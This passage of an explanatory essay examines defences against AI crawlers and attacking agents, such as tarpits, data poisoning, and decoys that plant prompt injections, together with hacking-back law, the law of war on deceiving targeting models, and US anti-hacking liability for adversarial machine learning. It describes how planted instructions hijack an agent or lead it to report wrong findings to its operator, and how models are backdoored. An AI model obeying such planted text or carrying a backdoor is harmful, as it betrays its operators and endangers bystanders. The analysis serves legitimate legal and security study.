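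People who use screen readers, which read web pages aloud, could have a similar problem. A screen reader works from a page's code, so it may announce a link that the owner has hidden only by changing its colour or moving it off the screen. A blind visitor could then follow the link into a maze that sighted visitors never see. The owner can prevent this by also hiding the link from assistive software. Cloudflare says it uses both attributes and styling to hide its links, but owners who build their own traps may not be as careful.

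Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, is a much blunter tool. It produces an endless series of pages whose links lead only to more such pages. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that website owners can use it to protect their content or "offensively", to waste a crawler's resources. The project's own page, quoted in PC Gamer's *Coder creates an infinite maze to snare AI bots*, calls it deliberately malicious software and warns of a heavy load on the site owner's processor.

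Nepenthes also traps crawlers from search engines and the Internet Archive unless the site's owner exempts them. The site may then drop out of search results, and an archive's crawler may save meaningless pages or stop before it reaches the real ones. AI companies' crawlers, the intended targets, may be less affected, because many crawlers limit how many pages they take from one site. The United Nations University's *Beyond robot txt modern anti crawler mechanisms* notes that a crawler has reportedly escaped. An owner who doesn't exempt archive crawlers could therefore do more damage to an archive than to an AI company.

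Some traps also try to poison the data that crawlers collect. Iocaine, which was inspired by Nepenthes, does this by feeding them garbage. If this works, it harms the users of any model trained on that data, just as Nightshade does. *Feeding the crawlers*, a slide presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, a collection of fictional scholarly articles meant to poison search results as well as training data. These articles can affect bystanders, such as a student who finds one through a search engine, even if no AI company ever collects them.

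### Turning an AI intruder against itself

Defenders can also plant instructions for an intruder's language model agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a program that sets up decoy services with obvious weaknesses beside the real ones. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis hides an instruction in the reply. The agent's model reads the reply to decide what to do next, and may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection with the usual roles reversed, since the intruder operates the targeted model and the defender is the attacker in the neutral sense of the word.

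The passive version of Mantis lures the agent into a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders. This keeps the agent away from other targets and raises the cost of running its model. The active version gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine. In tests with two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, Mantis was more than 95 per cent effective. The team ran all the tests in isolated environments and acknowledged the legal and ethical problems of using the active version elsewhere.

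Mantis waits until someone exploits a decoy because the team regards this as good evidence of malice. The evidence is weaker for some decoys, such as a file server that sends its hidden instruction after an anonymous login, which has long been an ordinary way to download public files. Security testers also exploit weaknesses, with the owner's permission, and increasingly use agents to do it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that 14 variants of prompt injection all worked against AI security tools. A company that forgot to switch off its decoys could therefore take control of the computer of a tester it had hired.

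Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, note that sophisticated attackers routinely run their operations through compromised company servers, university networks and personal devices. If such a machine only relays traffic, the hidden instruction passes through it and takes effect wherever the agent runs its commands. But if the agent runs its commands on the compromised machine, the active version of Mantis gives the defender control of an innocent person's computer, which may hold that person's files and passwords. The defender cannot tell from the network address alone which has happened.

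Pasquini and colleagues concede that a skilled intruder can limit the damage by isolating the agent from the rest of the machine. The owner of a compromised computer has had no reason to take that precaution, so the active version may work best against innocent people. The passive version is much less dangerous because it doesn't take over any machine, but if the intruder is using a stolen account with an AI company, the account's owner may have to pay the increased bill.

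Later researchers have continued to mislead agents. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) used deceptive prompts and false leads that made an agent waste its budget and report wrong findings to its operator. But developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues now regard counterstrikes as a form of hacking back that defenders cannot generally use. They built decoys that only gather evidence. For example, a decoy may require a written explanation before releasing supposedly valuable keys, and the defender compares the agent's wording with samples from known models. With 15 candidate models, this method identified the right one about 90 per cent of the time.

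*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another contained approach. Once the defender has confirmed that a client is an attacker, a router sends all the client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker can break into the copy without affecting the real system. If a shop used this defence and mistook an honest customer for an attacker, the customer's order might appear to go through but never reach the real system. The shop could still correct the error, because it controls both the copy and the record of the order.

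### The debate over hacking back

Hacking back means breaking into or disrupting an attacker's systems in response to an attack. Raghavan and colleagues, lawyers at an American firm, describe a case where it looks attractive. An email company has mapped the servers of a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files until they pay, and has found a flaw in the gang's tools that would let the company send victims their decryption keys. These third parties lose their files if the company does nothing, but its employees could go to prison for intervening.

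*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the broader argument for letting technology companies help fight cybercrime, which by some estimates costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Some of these companies own much of the infrastructure involved and have intelligence capabilities close to those of a state, and they argue that the government should let them help.

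Supporters could insist on a proportionate response, such as sending out the keys and leaving the gang's servers alone. Proportionality limits what a defender may do to a guilty party, but it does not help an innocent party mistaken for the gang. Even if the defender identifies the gang correctly, attacking a virtual machine that the gang rents in a data centre may affect other customers who share the same hardware. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* adds that private attacks could disrupt police investigations.

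A defence can also harm third parties by provoking retaliation. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not count on that deterrent, and its customers would suffer if an attack took down its services.

Raghavan and colleagues explain that United States law generally lets defenders act within their own networks, but anti-hacking law limits what they can do outside them. A company may put a digital tripwire in a file to record who opens it, but it may break the law if the tripwire keeps reporting after a thief has copied the file to another computer. An AI agent that defends a network could cross this boundary without anyone deciding that it should, and the company would still be liable.

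Companies can lawfully act outside their own networks with a court order. In 2020, Microsoft obtained one to disable the addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers. Getting an order is slower than hacking back, but a judge examines the evidence first.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Officials must approve each operation in writing, and they cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. They can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company must stop if an operation goes beyond its approved limits, for example by accidentally attacking Americans,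 systems in the United States or systems that Americans control. The memorandum gives no similar example for third parties abroad, such as a foreign clinic whose server a gang has hijacked.

The law firm Cooley points out other gaps in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Hosting companies may not know that an operation is running through their systems until something breaks. The memorandum gives injured parties no new claim against the government, and it is unclear whether they could sue the participating company under federal anti-hacking law. Participants could also face prosecution abroad, because an American contract gives no immunity from another country's laws.

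CSIS recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year, then review it. This would encourage companies to join, but it could also take away an injured bystander's best chance of compensation unless Congress provided another route to it. CSIS also suggests a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This seems safer, because a court can order the return of money more easily than it can undo damage to a hospital's computers. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and legal protection were still unresolved in October.

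Some members of Congress would use letters of marque, the licences under which private shipowners once captured enemy vessels. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, published by Senator Mike Lee's office in July 2026, announced a bill that would let the president issue them to private hackers. Its targets would include "foreign adversaries" as well as criminals, whereas the August programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government. Criminal and government groups are difficult to tell apart because some gangs work partly for states. CSIS warns that distinguishing them could take months, by which time the chance to stop an attack may have passed.

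### What makes a defence a new attack?

The boundary of the defender's network is a useful legal guide, but it does not always show where harm will occur. Mantis and Iocaine only send replies from the defender's own server, yet the damage may happen on a stranger's computer or in a model that thousands of people use. A defence is contained if its effects stay where the defender can see and reverse them. It becomes a new attack if it works by making someone else's system act against that person's wishes. The passive version of Mantis is therefore an attack, though a mild one that may well be justified.

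Assuming that the defender has identified the wrong party makes defences easier to compare. A customer who loses access for 15 minutes can try again, and a shop can recover an order from an isolated copy of its website. If the defender takes over someone's computer, that person may never find out who did it, and the defender may not know whom to tell.

Adversarial training passes the containment test because it changes only the operator's model, but it can still do lasting harm. For example, it can make a car's software less reliable at recognising the sign at a pedestrian crossing. Pedestrians there have no way of knowing this, so they cannot appeal as a banned customer could.

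## In war, who is the attacker when a weapon's AI is deceived?

Armed forces use machine learning to find and identify targets, and their opponents have good reason to make it fail. Suppose a soldier hangs a patterned banner on a wall, an enemy drone's software mistakes the wall for a tank, and the drone fires, killing people behind the wall. It is unclear whether the attacker is the operator who launched the drone or the soldier who deceived its software. The answer matters because the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places its strictest duties to protect civilians on the attacker.

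In this body of law, "attacker" is a legal status that either side can hold, so whoever deceives the weapon is called the countermeasure's author here, or "author" for short. The operator is the armed force that runs the weapon.

### What counts as an attack

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack is any act of violence "against the adversary", even a defensive one. The word does not imply wrongdoing, since shelling an enemy tank is an attack and usually lawful.

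Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, it may not attack if it expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. It must also take precautions, such as checking the target, choosing the weapon and the moment that put the fewest civilians at risk, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

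A party whose operation falls short of an attack has lighter duties. It must still distinguish civilians from fighters, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect those under its control from the effects of attacks as far as is feasible. As Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the main duty it does not have is proportionality, so it does not need to ask whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Constant care still forbids a trick that would obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street.

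Neither side can use the other's breach to excuse its own. If one side endangers civilians by deceiving a drone, the drone's operator must still keep the drone as reliable as possible.

A printed pattern is not violent in itself, which makes it hard to classify as an attack. Lawyers had the same difficulty with cyber operations, and most now look at the effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of the law in this area, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury, damage or destruction. States disagree about operations that disable something without physically damaging it. According to *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, Denmark, Israel and Peru recognise only physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan are among those that may accept a loss of function. Poisoning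 that made a targeting system useless without physically damaging it could count as an attack only on the wider view.

### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, sorts countermeasures by strategy, meaning the military benefit the deceiver hopes to get from the system's errors. In a false positive, the system treats something as a target when it should not. The deceiver uses a "military false positive" to make the weapon fire at the operator's own forces, and a "civilian false positive" to make it fire at civilians, perhaps to turn the local population against the operator. With an "agnostic false positive", the deceiver wants the weapon to waste its fire and doesn't care whether it hits a bus or a tree.

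In a false negative, the system misses a real target, such as the deceiver's soldiers. In a "random drop", the deceiver wants the system to make errors of any kind, often so that the operator stops trusting it and withdraws it.

The table shows how Kwik connects each strategy to the author's state of mind. "Known" means the author is virtually certain of the harm, and "suspected" means the author thinks it highly probable.

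| Strategy | Harm to the operator's forces | Harm to civilians | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The author's purpose | Known, suspected or not in mind | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Known, suspected or not in mind | The author's purpose | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Known, suspected or not in mind | Known, suspected or not in mind | Yes, if either harm is reasonably foreseeable |
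| False negative | Not in mind | Not in mind | No, unless seriously weakening the operator's forces is enough |
| Random drop | Suspected at most | Suspected at most | Yes, if either harm is reasonably foreseeable |

In the first two rows, the author wants violence, which makes the author an attacker even if the weapon misses. A civilian false positive is always unlawful, but a military one can be lawful because the author is entitled to destroy the operator's equipment. The author then has all the duties of an attacker, including checking that the weapon will fire at military targets, estimating the harm to people nearby and, if possible, triggering the error when few civilians are around. An author who goes ahead despite foreseeing excessive harm carries out an indiscriminate attack and may be guilty of a war crime.

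Whether agnostic false positives and random drops count as attacks depends on the circumstances. A pattern that makes a weapon see tanks everywhere may be harmless in an open field but deadly in a city. Kwik gives the example of a system that protects convoys by firing at suspected ambushers. Someone who reduces its accuracy in urban areas can expect it to shoot civilians, even without knowing when or whom. A countermeasure is an attack if harm to soldiers or civilians is foreseeable, even if the person behind it is indifferent about who gets hit.

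The strategies in the table are objectives, and the two middle columns record mental states, but motive plays no part. Kwik assumes that whoever deceives the AI seeks a military advantage, but the result in the table would be the same for someone who turned a weapon on villagers out of hatred.

### The turtles and the uniform

Kwik applied the scheme to a hypothetical massacre in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post on Articles of War, a law blog hosted by the United States Military Academy at West Point. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. A market vendor gives away turtle figurines, and the guns kill dozens of people on their way home. Public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Weeks later, Alpha's investigators conclude that the enemy, Beta, had printed the turtles with a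 pattern like the one Athalye and colleagues produced in 2017, which made the guns classify them as rifles.

Beta wanted the guns to kill civilians, so this is a civilian false positive. Handing out the turtles was itself an attack, which Beta carried out through Alpha's guns without ever controlling them. Beta needed only a 3D printer and a skilled team. The attack broke the ban on attacking civilians, and the people responsible might face prosecution for war crimes.

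Beta could have been the attacker even with a different purpose. Suppose it had left the turtles beside a road so that the guns would waste ammunition while its soldiers passed elsewhere. That would be an agnostic false positive, but still an attack if Beta could foresee that villagers would pick up the turtles. Alpha has duties too. It could hardly have claimed to be taking constant care if it had kept the guns running after the first unexplained deaths.

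In another of Kwik's examples, Beta's soldiers wear a pattern that makes them invisible to an autonomous tank, so they can walk up to it and destroy it. The pattern works like camouflage and makes the tank less violent. On the usual view, wearing it is not an attack, although destroying the tank is. Some lawyers would also count wearing the pattern as an attack, because they define hostile acts to include anything that directly weakens the enemy's military capacity. The choice of definition makes little difference to civilians, because a tank that overlooks soldiers is not much more dangerous to anyone else, so Beta could easily meet an attacker's duties.

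This is true only of what Kwik calls "pure" false negatives. If Beta hid its soldiers by poisoning the tank's model, the model might also become less accurate on other people, as models did outside the target groups in experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. The tank might then fire at someone it would otherwise not have targeted.

### How much must the author foresee?

No treaty deals specifically with deceived AI. The most detailed guidance on interference with weapons is in the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), which sets out a group of experts' understanding of the law and does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent that they control it and for as long as they do. The commentary also covers a hacker who interferes with a weapon without fully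 controlling it, which is closer to what a deceptive pattern does.

According to the commentary, a hacker who knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at targets of their choice is responsible for the consequences, as is one who intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If an operation foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate, the experts concluded only that it is likely to conflict with the duties to take constant care and to protect civilians. Those duties also bind parties that are not attacking.

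Kwik distinguishes the last two situations by the hacker's intent. On this reading, a hacker who wants indiscriminate fire becomes the attacker, but if the hacker merely foresees it, the operator keeps the attacker's duties. The wording of the Oslo Manual's commentary partly supports this, because it still describes the attacks as the enemy's own. However, the commentary's third paragraph applies "in the circumstances described" in the second, where the hacker intends the harm. Read literally, the third paragraph may only add further breaches by the same hacker, which would leave open who the attacker is when the hacker merely foresees the harm.

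Kwik argues that whoever deceives a weapon's AI should have an attacker's duties if they can foresee the harm. Even a careful operator often cannot detect a deceptive pattern before the weapon has misfired. Whoever uses the pattern knows where it is and what it is supposed to do, and can choose another place or time. If only the operator has an attacker's duties, the person who can foresee the harm does not have to weigh it. The argument is weaker if the operator knew that its opponent used such patterns and could have tested for them, so Kwik keeps the operator responsible for countermeasures that it can foresee and identify.

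William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer and one of the main contributors to the *Tallinn Manual*, puts more weight on the intent of the party that deceives the weapon. He uses the word "parry" for turning violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. In his view, a party that parries does not become the attacker, because it is not using the weapon as its own. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), Boothby suggests that the state that fired a deflected weapon remains the violent actor. He also accepts that in many cases between mere deflection and complete control, it will be hard to tell the attacker from the victim.

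The two tests often agree, since someone who deflects a missile without knowing where it will go can foresee little of the harm. They can disagree when the deceiver does not want to hit anyone but can foresee that someone will be hit. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to protect their military sites and did not want homes destroyed, so he classifies the ruse as an agnostic false positive. Boothby could call it a parry. Under Kwik's test, it would be an attack if the British could foresee where the bombs were likely to land.

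### Poisoning, backdoors and bad advice

Kwik expects backdoors to qualify as attacks more readily than other kinds of poisoning, because harm is easier to foresee when the poisoner controls when and where the error occurs. Suppose someone poisons a targeting model to make it more likely to fire, but the operator will not use the model for a month and may then use it anywhere. The poisoner cannot estimate civilian harm for missions that nobody has planned. Kwik considers it unreasonable to demand a proportionality assessment in such a case, although the poisoning may still breach the duty of constant care. The delay also gives the operator time to find the fault.

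Someone with a backdoor into the model can watch the street and decide whether to show the weapon its trigger, and so can make the assessment that the law requires of an attacker. The harm can also be greater, because an army may run the same model in its whole fleet. The operator may have reviewed the weapon conscientiously, as the Protocol requires for new weapons, and approved it because the model behaved normally in every test.

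Under a test based on foresight, an author who spreads poisoned data widely may have fewer duties than one who plants a precise backdoor, even if the poisoned data kills more people, because the first knows less about who will suffer. Asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen reduces this problem, because authors then gain nothing by refusing to think about the consequences. The problem remains when the effects are unpredictable.

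Deciding who is responsible is even harder when the model only gives advice. For example, someone might poison the language model in a system that recommends targets to a human officer. In Kwik's view, lawyers would then need to ask whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice, and whether the person who poisoned the model could foresee that the officer would follow it.

### When only a machine is fooled

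The law of war allows most deception, including camouflage and false signals, but it forbids perfidy, which means gaining an enemy's confidence that someone is entitled to legal protection, intending to betray that confidence. The most serious form is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. A typical example is a soldier who pretends to be a Red Cross worker and then opens fire.

Suppose Beta's soldiers instead wear sunglasses that make Alpha's tank classify them as Red Cross staff, and they use the opportunity to destroy it. Lawyers could see the tank as an extension of its operator's will, so that deceiving the tank deceives Alpha. Kwik prefers to read "adversary" in the treaty to mean a human, because a machine only executes its programming. On this reading, deceiving a tank that acts alone is not perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label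 and cancels a strike.

Kwik's reading has the strange result that an army would lose protection against this kind of treachery as it automated its weapons. A person decided that the tank should spare Red Cross staff and relied on the label to identify them. If armies learn that they cannot trust the label, they may program their weapons to ignore it, which would endanger real aid workers.

Intent is also difficult to establish because Beta cannot see the tank's output. Its engineers may know only that the sunglasses work, not whether the tank classifies the wearer as a Red Cross worker or a bush. Kwik thinks an intention to abuse legal protection is easier to establish if the designer deliberately sought a protected label.

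The ban on misusing protective emblems, such as the red cross, is stricter. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error that posing as the Red Cross deters intruders. They conclude that this would probably break the rule even if the operators had not foreseen it and only another AI system was deceived, because displaying the emblem improperly is itself a violation. The same reasoning would apply to a soldier who wore a red cross only to fool a camera. Sunglasses that show no emblem to anyone are a harder case. Lawyers have not settled whether an internet address can count as a protected sign.

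A similar dispute concerns human shields. Some proposed weapons would hold their fire if they detected too many civilians near a target. An army could use a pattern that makes such a weapon detect dozens of civilians on the roof of its compound. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. Kwik compares it to a false rumour that people live next to an arms depot, but accepts that others could reasonably disagree. The trick may even prevent deaths at first, but it endangers civilians later if the weapon's operator discovers it and begins to discount detections of real people.

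### Redirected missiles and the author's own civilians

CCDCOE examines a war in which State A launches four missiles at State B. Three of the incidents involve hackers from State B. The same definition of attack applies even though nobody deceives a machine learning model, and the incidents raise the question of what the definition means by "against the adversary".

In one incident, State B's hackers take over a missile that they expect to kill State B's civilians and send it back towards a civilian neighbourhood in State A. CCDCOE considers this a new and unlawful attack. Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, also treats sending a missile back at the enemy as an attack. State B has a duty to protect its own civilians, but only through feasible measures, and both analyses use this limit to avoid a conflict between that duty and the ban on unlawful attacks.

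Another missile is heading for a civilian neighbourhood in State B because State A relied on bad intelligence. State B's hackers wrongly believe that it will hit a military target. Their commander has told them that State B could accuse State A of a war crime if the missile hit the neighbourhood, so they steer it there. CCDCOE concludes that this is not an attack, because State B controlled the neighbourhood and so the violence was not "against the adversary". State B instead violated its residents' right to life under human rights law.

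The two states fight for control of a third missile, which crashes in a neighbourhood in State B. The hackers' interference is again not an attack. The Oslo Manual suggests that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible here. But according to CCDCOE, State B bears at least some responsibility if it could predict that the struggle would put its own people at greater risk. In that case, it may also have breached the duty of constant care and the right to life.

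In the remaining incident, State A learns that its missile is about to hit a home and steers it into an empty car park. CCDCOE counts even this as a new attack, because State A knowingly directed violence at a new place. The attack also appears to be unlawful, since a car park with no military use is a civilian object. CCDCOE acknowledges that this puts State A in a difficult position and suggests addressing it by changing other parts of the law, such as the defences available to an attacker.

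In Kwik's table, a civilian false positive is always an attack, but this reading of "against the adversary" would add an exception. A party that deceived an enemy weapon into killing civilians under that party's own control would not be the attacker, even if it intended the deaths. Using the turtles would still be an attack because Alpha occupied the town, even if the villagers were Beta's citizens. Britain's false intelligence would not be an attack, because the bombs fell on British homes.

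### What jamming can and cannot show

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Neither exploits a model's dependence on data, so they are only analogous to attacks on machine learning. But both can make a weapon go wrong without giving the side using them full control of it, and armies already use them widely.

In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs imagines a state that jams satellite-guided drones heading for its military headquarters. One veers into a nearby apartment building and kills several civilians. Nijs argues that the jamming was an attack because the state expected at least some of the drones to crash. This contradicts Boothby's view of the parry. For Nijs, an attack requires foreseeable harm but not control over where the weapon lands.

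The defender directed its attack at the drones, which are military objects, so it did not break the ban on attacking civilians even if it foresaw that some might die. It still had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of stopping the drones. If it was unsure that jamming would work, perhaps because the drones might have a second navigation system, that advantage could justify less harm. In a densely populated area, it might have had to use other air defences if they were available and safer.

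On this account, both sides are attackers, because the state that launched the drones attacked the headquarters and the defender attacked the drones. Nijs infers that the launching state need not include deaths caused by the jamming in its proportionality assessment, although it should make its drones robust against known kinds of interference. That division of duties protects civilians only if both sides accept it. If the defender's lawyers follow Boothby and the launching state's lawyers follow Nijs, each side can leave the people in the apartment building out of its assessment.

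Focusing on the drones also avoids CCDCOE's objection that the building belonged to the defender's own side. By the same argument, a deceptive pattern would be an attack whenever its maker could expect it to crash an enemy drone.

The analogy is weaker for detection. An operator can often tell that a drone has lost its satellite signal, but a model that has misread a pattern may show no sign of the error. Kwik gives the author an attacker's duties because the operator cannot foresee the problem. That reason is more persuasive for deceptive patterns than for jamming.

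### Drones that cross a border

Interference with a weapon can also harm people in countries that are not fighting. On 7 May 2026, three Ukrainian drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. One exploded at an oil storage site 40 kilometres from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. In March, other Ukrainian drones had crashed in Lithuania and Latvia, and one had struck the chimney of an Estonian power station. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted the May drones using electronic warfare. Observers widely blame Russian interference, but it is uncertain whether Russia meant to send the drones across the border.

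Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* considers both spoofing and jamming as explanations. Most reports point to spoofing, which can sometimes steer a drone to chosen coordinates. Some commentators have suggested that a jammed drone fell back on its onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian oil terminal for a similar Russian one. If so, the jamming caused the drone to rely on the model, but nobody deceived the model.

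The table summarises Just Security's conclusions, assuming that Russian interference caused the incursions.

| Legal question | If Russia diverted the drones on purpose | If the diversion was an unintended side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Did Russia violate the Baltic states' sovereignty? | Yes | Yes, even if it could not foresee the result |
| Did it violate their neutrality? | Yes | Probably, because it could foresee the result |
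| Did it use force against them? | Yes, at least where the drones caused damage | Arguably, if it ignored a risk it knew or should have known about |
| Did it start an armed conflict with them? | Yes, if it meant to cause harm and did so | Probably not |

The Baltic states' simplest claim is that Russia violated their sovereignty, because they need to show only that Russian interference contributed to the incursions. A neutrality claim requires weighing Russia's interest in protecting its infrastructure against its neighbours' interest in staying safe, and Just Security calls this a close case. The United Nations Charter bans force "against" another state. Just Security reads this as requiring some purpose, but accepts "wilful disregard" of a risk that Russia should have known about as a substitute. However, a commander who should have noticed a risk but did not has been negligent, which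 falls short of wilful disregard.

Foreseeability also changes over time. The March incidents should have alerted Russian operators to the danger before May. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in a single night in November, and that all three countries briefly told some of their citizens to take shelter. If Russian interference diverted those drones as well, Russia could hardly call the result a surprise.

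Boothby raises the same problem for missiles, using a case in which State A deflects State B's missile and it kills people in State C. Boothby asks whether A, B or both have used unlawful force against C, and whether it matters if either knew in advance where the missile would fall, but leaves both questions open. People in State C are bystanders, and the uncertainty could leave them without a clear claim against anyone.

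### Can anyone prove what the author knew?

A classification based on mental states is of limited use if nobody can establish them. Kwik acknowledges Boothby's concession that intent is likely to be hard to establish in these cases. Whoever made a pattern may remove it as soon as it has worked, and armies keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

Kwik replies that criminal courts have the same difficulty and infer a state of mind from the evidence, which here would be the technical features of the countermeasure. A backdoor gives its author so much control over the timing and type of error that the author almost certainly wanted the result. Operators should therefore keep records and examine their systems after each use, because they may be the only ones who can work out what happened.

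How likely it is that someone set off the weapon deliberately depends on the trigger. If a weapon fires at a crowd after detecting an elaborate symbol that exists nowhere else, somebody probably showed it the symbol on purpose. If the trigger is an ordinary pair of sunglasses, a passer-by may have set it off by accident. The army operating the weapon also has an interest in finding evidence of a backdoor, since this would shift blame away from its decision to field an unreliable weapon.

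Kwik's other reply is that the framework is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act. A commander planning a countermeasure knows its purpose and does not have to prove that purpose to anyone. This is a good defence of the framework as a guide to planning, but it does little to help survivors who want to know who was responsible.

Boothby considers a case with machines on both sides, in which the AI in State B's weapon chooses a target and an AI defence in State A interferes with it, so that the weapon hits civilians. Prosecutors would have to decide whether the perpetrator was the person who fired the weapon or the person responsible for the defence, and Boothby doubts whether criminal law could sensibly apply. Under Kwik's test, the answer would depend on what the people who deployed the defence could foresee. Kwik has found a similar limit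 with drone swarms, whose members coordinate with each other. If someone feeds false messages into a swarm, neither side may be able to predict what it will do, and the table then gives no definite answer about who is mainly responsible for the harm.

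## When does tricking a model break the law?

Outside war, a prosecutor charging someone with deceiving a model would probably start with anti-hacking laws. Legislators wrote most of these laws with break-ins in mind, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to deceive a model has not broken into a computer. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to five hypothetical attacks and finds plausible arguments for and against liability in each.

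The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including mobile phones. Most attacks on machine learning are covered by two of its offences, access without authorisation under section 1030(a)(2) and damage under section 1030(a)(5). Victims can also sue under either section if they meet a threshold, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year.

### Access and the closed gate

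A person breaks the access rule by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding the access they have, and obtaining information as a result. Courts usually read "intentionally" to mean that the person set out to gain the access, and do not require a plan to harm or defraud anyone. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar conclude in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that a researcher who bypasses a login to look for security flaws is as liable as a thief, unless the operator agreed to the test. The Justice Department has said it will not prosecute good-faith researchers, but it could change that policy at any time.

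Motive matters more to the maximum sentence, which does not depend on how many people were hurt. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain, meant to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

Courts long disagreed about whether people who misuse a system they have permission to use are accessing it without authorisation. The Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had searched a police database for information to sell. The officer was entitled to search the database for police work, and the Court held that his corrupt purpose did not make the search unauthorised.

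The Court's test is whether the gates are "up or down", meaning whether a person is allowed to enter a system, or an area within it such as a file, folder or database. Someone who is allowed in does not exceed their access by breaking a rule about how to use the information there, although they may be breaking a contract or another law. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a written policy can also close one.

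### Damage and degrees of fault

The damage rule contains three offences, each requiring a different level of fault. The table gives the maximum prison term for a first offence that causes a harm listed in the statute.

| Section | What the person does | Fault regarding the damage | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intends it | 10 years |
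| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Is reckless about it | 5 years |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None, but must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms include a loss of $5,000, interference with medical treatment, physical injury to anyone, and a threat to public health or safety. Someone who commits the first offence and knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury can receive 20 years in prison, or life if a person dies. Unlike the access rule, the damage rule therefore covers harm to bystanders, but only if the attacker has also damaged a computer.

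"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court applied this definition to a union's flood of calls and emails to an employer, because it made the employer's systems harder to use. In *Mitra*, another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose radio signals disrupted emergency dispatchers. Courts generally do not treat leaking a secret as damage, because the data remain complete and usable.

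A good motive does not excuse damage. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, customers complained that their internet provider had slowed file sharing by sending signals that reset their connections. The court held that a transmission need not be malicious to break the law.

### Applying the rules to each technique

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies both rules to eight kinds of attack. It assumes that the target is a paid image recognition service and that the attacker is an ordinary customer who sees only the model's outputs. The paper was written before *Van Buren*, so it gives one set of conclusions for courts that read the access rule narrowly and another for courts that read it broadly. The conclusions under the narrow reading are now the better guide. The table combines those conclusions with Albert and colleagues' findings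 on prompt injection by people who already have access to the model.

| Technique | Does it break the access rule? | Does it break the damage rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | No | No |
| Model extraction | No | No |
| Recovery of training data | No | No |
| Reprogramming a model to do a different task | No | Yes |
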